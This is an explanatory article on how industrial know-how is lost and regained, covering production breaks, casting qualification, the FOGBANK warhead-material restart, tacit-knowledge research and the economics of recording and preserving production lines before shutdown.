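# Loss of industrial know-how and the difficulty of restarting abandoned production

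## What is lost when production stops?

Industrial know-how is the practical ability to make a product to specification, in quantity and at an acceptable cost. A firm or a country can lose it through disuse. When a factory stops making a product, the workers retire or take other jobs, the firm scraps or stores the tools, and the suppliers turn to other customers. A buyer who returns fifteen years later with the original drawings may find that nobody can fill the order. Armed forces often meet this problem because they keep ships, aircraft and missiles in service for decades after production ends, and then want more of them or spare parts. Much of the evidence therefore comes from military programs, many of them American.

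A production break is the time between the last unit of one production run and the first unit of the next. A restart is the resumption of production after a break. Some buyers avoid a break by paying for a warm line, a production line that keeps running at a low rate so that its workers and suppliers stay in practice. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, 1993), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Department of Defense, instead uses "warm" for an idle line with its tools in place and a few caretakers, and calls the running kind "low-rate production". The distinction matters because an idle line keeps its equipment but not its workforce. *Industrial Capabilities Program (ICP)* (2011), an instruction from the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the US armed forces, uses the term "minimum sustaining rate".

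### What one cast part needs

Casting is a good example because the method is old. Erbe (2016), in *New Technology, Ancient Industry*, dates the oldest known casting to 3200 BC, and the principle is still to pour molten metal into a mould and let it set. A cast part might be, for example, a curved light-alloy fitting for a military cargo aircraft.

The foundry starts from a design, made up of a drawing with dimensions and tolerances and a specification for the alloy. It then needs a pattern, which is a model of the part. Moulders pack sand around the pattern, remove the pattern and pour metal into the hollow. Craftsmen make traditional patterns by hand, and the Defense Logistics Agency describes these patterns as expensive and slow to produce. An official quoted by Erbe says the tooling for a large item can cost as much as $1 million. The foundry also needs its own settings for how hot to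 pour the metal, where it should enter the mould and how long it should cool. The US Department of Defense's *Securing Defense-Critical Supply Chains* calls such details a manufacturing "recipe". Vendors often control the recipe, which makes it hard for the department to buy replacement parts from anyone else at a reasonable price.

Heat treatment, which follows casting, is harder to document. *CAST-IT* (Truitt, 2026), a review of a programme that helps the US military buy castings, explains that a light alloy begins to age on its own after annealing (controlled heating that softens it). It soon becomes impossible to straighten properly, so workers have to correct any warping at once. They check the result in a go/no-go gauge, a fixture that the part either fits or does not. A foundry sales manager quoted by the American Metalcasting Consortium (2025) says that straightening often takes fixtures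 "and/or extremely experienced workers". The consortium found that specialist heat-treatment firms held formal accreditation for the process but often lacked the experience to straighten a casting accurately in the time available.

A laboratory then pulls test specimens of the metal to check that the heat treatment worked, and the buyer measures the first finished piece, the "first article", against the drawing. These checks are part of qualification, the testing that shows a process, supplier or part meets its specification before the buyer accepts its output. Qualification can take longer than making the parts. Monroe (2024), in *Castings and Forgings Struggle with the National Defense Industrial Strategy*, estimates that a plant's initial approval takes 18 to 48 months and costs $1 million to $3 million for certain Navy steel castings, and takes 9 to 18 months and costs $200,000 to $400,000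 for an Army steel specification. Monroe represents the steel founders' trade association and blames the Pentagon's buying practices for much of its members' trouble, so these figures may be too high.

The foundry is one part of a supply chain. Tier-one suppliers sell to the final assembler, tier-two suppliers sell to tier one, and so on. The fitting might pass from a tier-three alloy producer to a tier-two foundry to a tier-one machine shop, with a heat treater and a test laboratory also involved. The foundry needs state and federal operating permits. It also needs pattern makers, moulders, furnace hands, inspectors, and a supervisor who can look at a bad batch and tell which of these workers to ask about it.

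Larger products need the same kinds of things in larger numbers. On the scale US defence programmes use to judge whether they are ready to manufacture, materials, manpower, tooling, test equipment and facilities must all be proven on a pilot line before production begins (MITRE, 2025). Aircraft makers at a RAND workshop in 1992 drew up a longer list of 40 items useful for a restart, from bills of material and software source code to master gauges. Birkler counts 26 of them as required. Hardly any of the 40 concern people. The list includes a record of key personnel, videos of the work and lessons learned, but only as optional items. Birkler argues that planners must assume essentially none of the original workers will be there when production restarts, so anything they store has to be useful to newcomers. This assumption was workable for an aircraft industry that still employed plenty of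 people in related trades, but Birkler warns that it might fail where a whole generation of skilled workers has dispersed.

### What the drawings leave out

Straightening a fresh casting takes tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down or cannot fully write down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that there are things we know but cannot tell. He later put this in the form that people usually quote, that we can know more than we can tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and even while holding a mistaken theory of it. Polanyi's explanation is that she relies on many small movements while attending to the riding, and if she switches her attention to the movements themselves, she can no longer ride properly.

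Polanyi acknowledges that engineers film and analyse skilled movements and that masters teach apprentices. Motion studies recover some of the elementary acts, but learning these separately is not enough to acquire a skill, because the learner must still find the knack of coordinating them. Teaching works because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow incomplete instructions. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they learn to diagnose it at the bedside.

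Polanyi was writing about individual skill and perception. Factories also depend on simpler unwritten knowledge, such as the fact that the third oven runs hot or that one supplier's sand needs drying. Nobody wrote these things down because everybody on the factory floor knew them. An interviewer could record them before the workers leave, but the feel for how far to bend a casting is passed on mainly through practice.

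### After the line closes

Some workers retire and others change trades. Those who return after a long gap are slower at first because they have lost some of the efficiency they had gained. Engineers plot this gain as the learning curve, which shows labour per unit falling regularly as more units are made.

Patterns, dies and fixtures take up floor space that the owner could use for paying work. Birkler found that contractors have little reason to store them, since no current contract covers the cost. Some manufacturers even had reason to make sure an old line could never reopen and compete with their next product. Dean Hutchins, who managed casting and forging research at the Defense Logistics Agency, told Erbe that when the agency wants a part it last bought 10 or 20 years ago, it has to find the tooling or remake it. Another agency official says in New Equipment Digest's *Partnership Aims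 to Ensure Future of Defense Forgings* that whoever locates the original tooling has probably also found "the place with the trained people".

Suppliers can leave before the production line closes. Birkler points out that some suppliers for a large weapon finish their share several years before the assembler delivers the last unit, so their break in production begins years before the official one. Losing even a few suppliers can do damage. The Department of Defense found that after key heat-treatment plants on the US West Coast shut, manufacturers had to keep shipping half-finished parts to plants elsewhere, which lengthened schedules and added cost.

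Engineers use the term "parts obsolescence" when nobody makes a component of a design any longer. The Defense Standardization Program's *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages (DMSMS)* counts a supplier as lost once it stops producing or supporting a needed item, even if the firm is thriving. The Department of Defense's manual *Management of Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages* (2022) gives average times for closing such cases, based on 39,535 of them. A simple substitute took 136 days, an extension of production or support 440, and a complex redesign or the replacement of a system 644. These averages are rough, because programmes may differ on when they call a case closed and may leave one open if the shortage is still years off. A restart after a long break can also face many such cases at once.

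Birkler expects military standards, purchasing regulations, local taxes, and health, safety and environmental laws all to have changed by the time production restarts. Monroe estimates that a plant needs 9 to 12 months and $1 million to requalify for the Navy's steel castings. When a rule is relaxed, only those who know about the change benefit. In 2022 the Air Force began to let foundries use unaccredited heat treaters for certain castings, provided that an accredited laboratory did the tensile tests. Truitt describes a supplier who was still insisting on the old requirement in 2026, at a cost of about $1,000 a part on an order for 250.

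Records can also disappear within a few years as departments reorganise and plants move, which is why Birkler advises keeping copies in different places. Those that survive may be wrong, since thousands of a weapon's drawings can lack the latest changes at any given time. The American Metalcasting Consortium's *MCM Turbocharger Tube* describes a cast tube whose drawing had faults in its dimensions and tolerances. The material specification was out of date, and nobody could identify the foundry that had made the original. DiPofi, Porter and Colvin note in *Casting & Forging* that when a vendor owns the data, the Defense Logistics Agency often defers to an original manufacturer from decades ago.

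Erbe cites a 2013 study in which items with a casting or forging made up 13 per cent of the agency's unfilled orders and 20 per cent of the oldest ones. The higher share among the oldest orders is consistent with these parts taking unusually long to place with a manufacturer.

### Lost knowledge, lost capacity and lost demand

People who say that a country has "lost the ability" to make something may mean any of three things. Lost knowledge means that nobody knows how to make the product, so even a firm with a working plant and a signed contract could not make it correctly. The usual example is FOGBANK, a secret material for nuclear warheads that the United States for a time could no longer make. Lost capacity means that people know how to make the product, but the plant, tools, approvals or suppliers have gone. Lost demand means that the plant and people could do the work, but nobody pays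 for it.

A shortage of skilled workers is hard to classify as a loss of either knowledge or capacity. *Reviving the Arsenal of Democracy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a welder can take years to get from apprenticeship to mastery. A country with too few welders has still lost only capacity, because those who remain can teach. It has lost the knowledge when no teacher is left and somebody must work out the method again. Replacing capacity is still slow. According to CSIS, it requires a site, permits, construction and machine tools, which alone can take years to arrive, and every supplier must then expand to match.

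Demand is often lost first, which leads to the other losses. Georgia Tech gives the example of the Tomahawk cruise missile, for which orders averaged 86 a year over a decade. Recent production ran below 200 a year, against a capacity goal of more than 1,000, because the manufacturer had matched its schedule to orders. Monroe makes a similar point about large steel castings, saying that foundries need a regular market for common products to keep the staff and equipment that special ones require. CSIS explains that contractors seldom build ahead of orders because the Pentagon is generally the only US buyer, so they could not recover the money if the contracts never came.

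The losses need not come in that order, so the question now also arises for production handed to AI. If AI systems come to run a supplier's design, operation and management, the people who could do the work may disperse while demand and plant stay healthy, with no break in production to signal the loss. Birkler had no information on restarts in which the original producer was no longer available, and people taking over from such a supplier could also have no original producer to turn to.

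Losses of demand, capacity and knowledge can look identical to a buyer, because any of them can leave a request for bids unanswered. This happened with valves for the US Navy. Truitt reports that a joint team sorted the problems into 18 categories and had resolved 13 of them by June 2026. One way to tell the three losses apart is to offer more money. If foundries then bid and deliver within months, the problem was demand. If they bid but ask for two years to make tooling and win approval, the problem was capacity. Parts that keep failing their tests suggest lost knowledge, but Truitt notes that measurement discrepancies can also cause a first article to fail unnecessarily.

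## How did the United States lose and regain the ability to make FOGBANK?

The composition and purpose of FOGBANK, a warhead material, are secret, but much of its production history is public. The US Department of Energy stopped making it around 1990. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided in 2000 to make it again and had usable material in 2008. The fullest public account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO staff interviewed officials at the weapons laboratories and factories, toured the plants, and published an unclassified summary of a classified report. They were examining how well NNSA managed its programmes, so they wrote much more about schedules and budgets than about the production process.

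### The plant closes

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made FOGBANK for the W76, a warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched Trident missiles. Production ran from 1975 to 1989, when Y-12 finished its work on the last W76s, according to Jonathan Last's *The Fog of War* in the Washington Examiner. By 1993 the production building was awaiting decommissioning.

Closing the FOGBANK facility made sense at the time. The Department of Energy had no further orders for the material, and the usual practice was to replace ageing warheads with new designs. That practice stopped when the United States gave up underground nuclear testing in 1992, because designers could no longer test new weapons. In January 1996 the department began a programme to refurbish existing warheads so that they would last another 20 to 30 years. The W76 would need new FOGBANK, but the department had already given up the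 means of making it.

GAO found that when the W76 refurbishment began in 2000, NNSA had few records of the 1980s process, and almost everyone who knew the work had retired or left. The only old production facility that remained was a pilot plant for small test quantities. Last describes engineers who opened the old warheads and found a strange substance they had no idea how to replicate. According to GAO, however, NNSA knew from the start that making FOGBANK was one of the programme's highest risks, and it drew up a plan.

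### The plan and the warning

NNSA planned to build a new plant early enough to relearn the process before full production began. During construction, staff would practise in the pilot plant. NNSA would also develop an alternative material that was easier to make.

NNSA considered a substitute in 2000 but soon dropped the idea, partly because it had made FOGBANK before and was confident it could do so again. A better reason was that Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs the nuclear part of the W76, could not yet show by computer simulation that a substitute would behave in exactly the same way. Another was that the Navy strongly preferred the original because it had a record in real nuclear tests, which no substitute could acquire after 1992.

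The confidence was harder to justify. NNSA's first refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, ran more than $300 million over budget and about two years late. In December 2000 GAO reported that restarting a run-down production complex and problems with safety and technician training had caused part of the delay. In its own review of the W87 programme, NNSA advised its managers to demonstrate processes "early and often" and cautioned that, when resources are limited, the belief that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often mistaken. GAO gives no date for this review, so the people who dropped the alternative in 2000 may not have seen it. But NNSA did not return to the alternative until 2007.

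An earlier start on a substitute might not have worked either. In the same years, NNSA tried to replace a plastic in the B61 bomb after tests showed that it did not work properly under certain conditions. The attempt added $11 million to the programme's cost, and NNSA never produced a plastic that kept its shape and worked under all delivery conditions. The programme met its schedule because the military relaxed its objectives, which let NNSA reuse the old plastic. NNSA no longer made that plastic, but it could take more from other B61s that it was dismantling. The government had also cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. Much of the effort had been unnecessary, because NNSA was testing against a 1960s requirement that the military no longer needed but did not formally change until March 2006.

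### A late plant and an idle pilot line

NNSA judged that two years would be enough to test and perfect the FOGBANK process. The first refurbished W76 was due in September 2007, so NNSA chose March 2005 as the opening date for the new plant at Y-12 and planned construction backwards from that date. According to GAO, the schedule made no allowance for delays or cost overruns. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility in 30 years, so it was out of practice at building plants as well as at making FOGBANK.

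The contractor underestimated the time needed to train and certify staff and to calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety guidelines applied. Late in the project, NNSA told the contractor to meet stricter rules for nuclear facilities, which required installing equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather. The W76 programme manager had no power to settle the dispute because a separate office was in charge of construction. The manager appealed to NNSA headquarters as soon as Y-12 missed the March 2005 date, but headquarters did not resolve the dispute. The plant opened about a year late, which left half the planned time for relearning the process.

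The pilot plant could have made up some of that time. NNSA ran it from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to the W87 and B61 programmes, which had higher priority. In 2004, NNSA saw that the new plant would be late and funded some more pilot work. Staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected product quality, and they adjusted the process. Former staff had probably known this, and the new staff needed only a few machines to rediscover it. GAO concluded that NNSA had missed chances to learn more before the main plant opened. It is unclear whether more pilot runs would have exposed the fault that later stopped production, because GAO does not discuss whether the pilot plant purified its material in the same way as the new one.

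### Bad batches and "Code Blue"

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA discovered problems in the final batches of FOGBANK. It launched an effort called "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the design laboratories and the factories. Computer simulations had improved by then, so NNSA also began developing an alternative material. It still had to delay the first warhead by a year, to September 2008.

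Y-12 had been making FOGBANK successfully since spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009). NNSA completed the first refurbished W76 warhead that September and announced in its newsletter in March 2009 that the refurbished W76 had entered the stockpile (NNSA, 2009). It delivered the last refurbished warhead in 2018.

NNSA's estimate of two years was about right, but the agency mistakenly planned as if nothing could delay the plant's opening. The plant opened in roughly March 2006 and was producing usable material about two years later.

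### The impurity

Los Alamos explained the failure in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts that most of the original staff were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records. The team worked in a new building that met modern health and safety requirements. The FOGBANK it made did not work as intended because it was purer than the original.

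The purification step in the original process left behind an impurity that slightly changed the material's structure, and a later step depended on that change. Nobody knew the effect mattered, so nobody had documented it, tested for it or controlled it. The modern purification step removed more of the impurity, and the quality of the final product fell.

After tracing the cause, the team worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, then added that amount in a separate step and monitored it. The original scientists had not understood or controlled the impurity's role in the 1980s, and Los Alamos noted that they had run into similar production failures.

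The retired staff could not have told their successors about the impurity, because they did not know about it. This complicates the usual description of FOGBANK as lost knowledge. They might still have helped, since someone with years of experience on the old line might have objected to a change in the purification step or had a habitual way of fixing a bad batch. That would have been tacit knowledge, but there is no way now to find out whether anyone had it.

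Better records could not have mentioned the impurity's role, but they could have described the old purification step precisely enough to copy. A faithful copy would have left the impurity in place, and the team could have made good FOGBANK without learning why it worked. But a plant built decades later is seldom a faithful copy, because equipment, ingredients and safety rules have changed, and any of those changes can remove something the old process needed.

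### What the delay cost

GAO put the overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on solving the production problem and $23 million on developing the alternative material. The largest share, $24 million, kept the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on standby during the 2008 fiscal year. Part of that money went to maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

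Last's Washington Examiner article gives a higher total because it adds the $69 million to the $23 million spent on the alternative, which GAO's $69 million figure already includes. However, the $69 million covers only the overrun, so it excludes whatever NNSA had originally planned to spend on the new plant.

The FOGBANK overrun was only 1 to 3 per cent of NNSA's estimated cost for the whole W76 refurbishment, whichever year's estimate is used. The estimate was $2.1 billion in fiscal year 2004, $6.2 billion in 2005 and $2.7 billion in 2006. It varied so much because NNSA kept changing the number of warheads and the kinds of cost it counted.

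The Navy had planned to start putting refurbished warheads on its submarines in April 2008. The delay forced it to wait until April 2009 and replace ageing parts in the old warheads in the meantime. NNSA kept its original end date by planning to refurbish more warheads each year. Its production officials warned that they might miss the new targets if they got no extra resources or if anything else went wrong, and they thought both were realistic possibilities.

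### Had NNSA really lost the knowledge?

GAO wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". NNSA denied this in an August 2009 FAQ, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said that it had not lost the recipe or forgotten how to make FOGBANK, but that the decision in the early 1990s to close and dismantle the plant had forced it to create new production capacity from scratch. It said any new capacity for such a complex material would meet difficulties, and conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had made the task harder. It also said the new FOGBANK was as good as the old, "if not better".

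By then the case had become part of a political argument. Some people cited FOGBANK as evidence that refurbishing old warheads would not work in the long run and that the country should design new ones. A *Washington Post* article that August linked the problem to an untrained workforce and outdated facilities. NNSA had an interest in showing that it was competent, and opponents of new warheads had one in showing that the problem was avoidable.

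NNSA's denial is hard to reconcile with its own earlier position. According to GAO, NNSA drew up its plan because it recognised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make FOGBANK. Los Alamos, a laboratory that NNSA oversees, put "lost knowledge" in the title of its article. The denial holds in a narrow sense, because enough records survived for the team to reconstruct a process, and the detail they were missing had never been part of the recipe. NNSA's emphasis on capacity also explains the trouble before the plant opened, when the contractor struggled with construction, staff certification and safety rules. It does much less to explain why a finished plant with certified staff then produced bad batches.

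*More Fog on FOGBANK*, from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argued that NNSA's poor planning and "managerial incompetence" had at least as much to do with the problem as the workforce or the facilities. GAO's dates support this. The plant opened about a year late, and the first warhead was a year late. If the plant had opened in March 2005 and the team had needed the same two years, it would have had usable FOGBANK by spring 2007, in time for the original deadline. Nobody can check whether the work would have gone at the same pace. Even if it had, the team would still have made the bad batches, only a year earlier, so poor management explains why the failure delayed the warheads but not why the batches failed.

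Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further, arguing that NNSA only needed to give some emphasis to restoring production. The group is right that NNSA recovered the material without having to design a new warhead. But Code Blue provided that emphasis, with both laboratories and factories giving FOGBANK priority, and it still missed its deadline. Godsberg, also on the disarmament side, did not play down the loss, and accepted in *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*, a post for the Federation of American Scientists, that the laboratories no longer knew how to make the material because of poor record-keeping and retirements.

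The evidence best supports GAO's account, in which NNSA had lost a good deal of practical knowledge by 2000 and its managers then wasted much of the time they had set aside for relearning it. The account needs one correction, because the original makers had never known the role of the impurity, which the team had to understand before it could control the process.

GAO has continued to use the case as a warning. In March 2020 testimony to Congress, quoted by the War Zone, GAO director Allison Bawden said that future warheads would need newly made explosives, including some that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993. She also cited the FOGBANK delay.

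Los Alamos now puts much more effort into its records. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Terrier, an AI tool that lets weapons researchers search more than two million documents on its classified network. The project's manager estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the laboratory's eight decades of papers. The documents include records from the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of warheads and recorded every process in detail. Y-12 kept few such records of FOGBANK, so a search in 2000 would have found little about the material and nothing about the impurity.

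## Can production know-how be written down and stored?

The FOGBANK team had to reconstruct a process that Y-12 had run for 14 years because the plant's records were sparse. Better record-keeping might help prevent such losses, but scholars have argued for half a century about how much. Sociologists who studied scientists copying one another's equipment found that written instructions were not enough. Some economists reply that much of the missing knowledge could have been written down, but nobody had thought it worth the effort.

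### Copying a laser

The best-known evidence concerns the TEA laser, a fairly small and cheap gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. It ran at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The laboratory had operated its first one in 1968 but kept the work secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

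*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the technique for building TEA lasers spread. Harry Collins, a sociologist then at the University of Bath, found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the lasers in the summer of 1971. He interviewed their staff at length and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

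Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Of the 12 links he mapped through which the know-how passed, 4 involved somebody moving temporarily to another laboratory. He twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser. One British group outside his sample built what looked like an exact copy of a successful laser, but could not get it to work or explain why, and gave up.

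Some of the knowledge passed on through personal contact was ordinary. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large capacitor. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode, but someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy part on the bench. The lead to the electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) would be too high for the laser to work. Even a correct circuit diagram would not prevent this mistake, because it shows which parts connect but not how far apart they sit.

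Visits often failed too, because the hosts did not know which features mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory needed his previous experience to see that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then thought insignificant. In another case, the source laboratory passed on equations for the electrodes' shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins reckoned that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

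Competition among the scientists, as well as tacit knowledge, contributed to these failures. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove you have done the work but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another scientist admitted to telling the truth but "not the whole truth". The early articles were written mainly to claim priority, so some people who failed to build a laser from them had been working from inadequate instructions. A later article gave scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. One American university laboratory set out to follow it, and began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins published before the result was known.

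He also acknowledged that the laser was an unusually favourable case for his argument. The field was so new that scientists had learned little of the relevant skill during their training. In a mature industry, by contrast, a welder or machinist hired for a restart may already have most of the skills the job needs.

Collins later studied a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Western scientists who spent years trying to repeat results that a Russian group had obtained about 20 years earlier. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread lubricated with pig grease, and the exact technique was too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group succeeded after exchanging visits with Moscow. But Collins suggested that adding a little more information to experimental reports would help others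 repeat the work.

### Can a whole society forget?

The University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing these weapons depends on skills that exist only in people. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in an important though qualified sense be "uninvented". Textbooks would still contain the physics, but anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to repeat much of the work of inventing them.

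MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is largely historical. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a summary for newspaper readers, they point out that a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American design in 1945. Stalin gave the work top priority, but Soviet scientists still took four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the two main American weapons laboratories. The designers were emphatic that their computer programs, some of them up to a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

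The Soviet and British cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the Soviet Union had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material in a country devastated by war, so the four years cover much more than learning to design. Both countries were also acquiring the skill for the first time, whereas a country that had lost it would start with its own archives and perhaps some former staff. FOGBANK is closer to what MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. Relearning how to make that one material took about two years after the new plant opened, in a weapons programme that had never shut down entirely.

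Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* as one part of the breakdown of a much larger system of materials, skills and institutions. The same applies to ordinary manufacturing. A retired foundryman may still have his skill, but he cannot use it or teach it properly without a foundry.

### The economists' reply

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), Cowan, David and Foray argued that scholars had stretched the word "tacit" to cover almost anything that people had not written down. Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* that they set aside knowledge that nobody could put into words as "not very interesting" and concentrated on knowledge that people could write down but had not. They argued that whether anyone writes it down depends on the "perceived costs and benefits".

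The main tool Cowan and colleagues use is the idea of a codebook, which Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, compares to a dictionary for translating between two languages. A drawing that tells a welder to follow a certain standard is complete for a reader who has the standard but nearly useless to anyone else. Members of a close-knit group may know their codebook so well that they never open it. An outsider who sees them working without manuals may conclude that their knowledge is tacit, even though somebody wrote it down long ago. Cowan and colleagues believed that many studies of tacit knowledge contained this mistake.

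Writing know-how down for the first time is expensive because people have to develop a vocabulary and agree on it. Later additions cost less, although somebody must keep the records consistent as practice changes. Kimble cites other economists who expect the investment to bring the best return where conditions are stable, as in a physical process, and a lower one for organisational skills that depend on shifting relationships. Recording a furnace schedule is therefore more likely to be worth the expense than recording how a shop floor deals with a late delivery.

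The laser study partly supports the economists. The length of an electrical lead, the inductance of a transformer and the looseness of a tolerance could each be recorded in a line of text. Some scientists withheld such details to stay ahead of rivals, a decision based on what they stood to gain or lose. But others left details out because they did not know the details mattered, so they could not have weighed whether to record them.

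Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) raised other objections in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* They insisted on separating knowledge about the world ("know-what") from skill ("know-how"), since a full written account of know-what does not supply know-how. They also argued that knowledge loses some of its original character when people codify it, and that codifying is not always progress. Kimble gives the example of Xerox, whose early attempts at managing knowledge concentrated on how the company thought its staff should work and ignored what they had learned in practice, which later turned out to be vital. A factory that saves only its official procedures could lose the same kind of knowledge.

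The boundary between the two kinds of knowledge can also shift. Polanyi gave the example of people recognising a familiar face without being able to say how, but Bartholomaei notes that a witness can rebuild a face for the police by choosing from pictures of noses and mouths. Steinmueller (2022) makes the point more generally in *Economics of knowledge codification*: new technology changes what people can codify.

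### What to save from a factory

When closing a production line, it helps to ask why a piece of know-how is missing from the files. Often somebody neglected to record it or declined to pay for the work. This is the case when dimensions, alloy specifications, test procedures, software or suppliers' names are missing or out of date, since all of these are easy to record.

Other facts, such as those about the capacitor lead and the FOGBANK impurity, would be just as easy to record if anyone noticed that they mattered. Exit interviews are a poor way to find such facts because the workers may not know them either. A firm could uncover some of them by asking newcomers to make the product from the files while experienced workers are still around to diagnose failures. But if the newcomers use the same ingredients and equipment as the experienced workers, they could make a good product without anyone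 discovering what it depends on.

People acquire some know-how only through practice, such as the feel for straightening a warm casting. Instructions and films may shorten the learning, but the learner still has to spoil some castings. *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, describes Collins's later distinction between skill that lies in the body and skill that belongs to a group. In the post's example, balancing on a bicycle is a bodily skill, but riding safely in traffic also requires knowing the unspoken conventions of the road, which vary from place to place. A factory has its own conventions, such as how an inspector treats a borderline part or which supplier's delivery dates to believe. Rehiring one expert may bring back a bodily skill, but these conventions depend on a group of people who have worked together.

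### Smart shutdown

A smart shutdown closes a production line while preserving the records, tools and supplier data needed to restart it later. Birkler includes a 40-item list from aircraft makers as a guide to such a shutdown. Only three of the 26 required items were expensive to keep: the fabrication and assembly tools, the master gauges, and machine tools that exist nowhere else. Birkler estimated that most items would cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the bulky ones no more than a few million.

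Birkler thought that extra care at shutdown might help most in purchasing, because bought-in items can make up 60 to 80 per cent of a modern weapon. A restart team would want the quantities, prices, lead times and acceptance criteria from the last production lots. It would also want an assessment, made with the critical suppliers before the line closed, of which items the market was likely to keep providing. The buyer could then support the supplier of any item that seemed vulnerable, or look for a substitute.

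The most striking figures come from Rockwell, which built the B-1 bomber. The company spent about $10 million of its own money storing special tooling from the B-1A, the first version, and estimated that this avoided about $1 billion in tooling costs for the later B-1B. On those figures, and ignoring interest, storage was worth its cost if the chance of a restart was greater than 1 in 100:

$$p > \frac{\$10\text{ million}}{\$1{,}000\text{ million}} = 0.01$$

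Even if Rockwell overstated the saving tenfold, the chance would still need to be only 1 in 10. Some caution is reasonable, because the company made the estimate itself and Birkler warns that such savings are hard to quantify afterwards. The case also concerns tools more than know-how. The B-1A never reached full production, so its workforce had little experience of volume production to preserve.

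Birkler describes a large aerospace firm that had an independent team spend about 18 months recording what its production workers did. Between 50 and 75 people worked on planning and preservation, and another 25 followed the last unit through every step of the line. They noted each difference between the written plan and the actual work, drew up checklists, videotaped critical operations and collected the patterns and other aids that workers used on the shop floor. They also asked all the production workers what they would pass on to a successor. At an assumed $100,000 per person per year, the planning and preservation staff alone would have cost $7.5 million to $11 million, about as much as Rockwell's storage.

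Comparing the plan with the work was a sensible way to find facts that nobody had thought to write down, but it could not reveal an effect that the workers did not know about, as with FOGBANK.

It is uncertain how much the full list would help a restart. Every firm that Birkler's team consulted agreed on its contents, but the restarted programmes in the study had taken only very limited steps at shutdown and still generally cost less than the originals. The list is therefore based on the judgement of experienced manufacturers, with no comparison of restarts with and without such a file.

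### Why firms seldom do it

Rockwell's decision was unusual, since no current contract normally covers such storage and much of the saving may go to the government. Birkler suggested that more firms might store their tools if restarts became common, since doing so would improve their chances of winning the work.

The government could pay instead, as Birkler recommended. In the past, however, the armed services also wanted to close lines quickly and at the lowest cost, because they expected a new system soon. Preserving everything would not make sense either. Birkler's team screened 115 weapon systems and judged only about 30 per cent to be potential candidates for restart, before considering whether a restart would be practical. For those candidates, cost is a weak reason not to preserve the line, because preserving it can cost less than disposing of its tools under government rules.

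Planning to preserve know-how has to begin no later than the last production order, while the suppliers are still at work. Staff then have to keep the files up to date for as long as the weapon stays in service and its design keeps changing. Birkler proposed a standing team of 10 to 15 people for a major weapon with a high probability of restart. Over 15 years that comes to 150 to 225 person-years, more than the aerospace firm's planning and preservation staff put in at shutdown. Some manufacturers preferred to leave the drawings as they were and correct them if the line ever reopened.

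Commercial firms have another reason not to write down their know-how. Kimble points out that know-how can give a company an advantage because rivals find it hard to copy, and a good written account makes copying easier. A firm may therefore choose not to record its methods, and lose them when the workers who know them leave.

### Using AI to search and capture know-how

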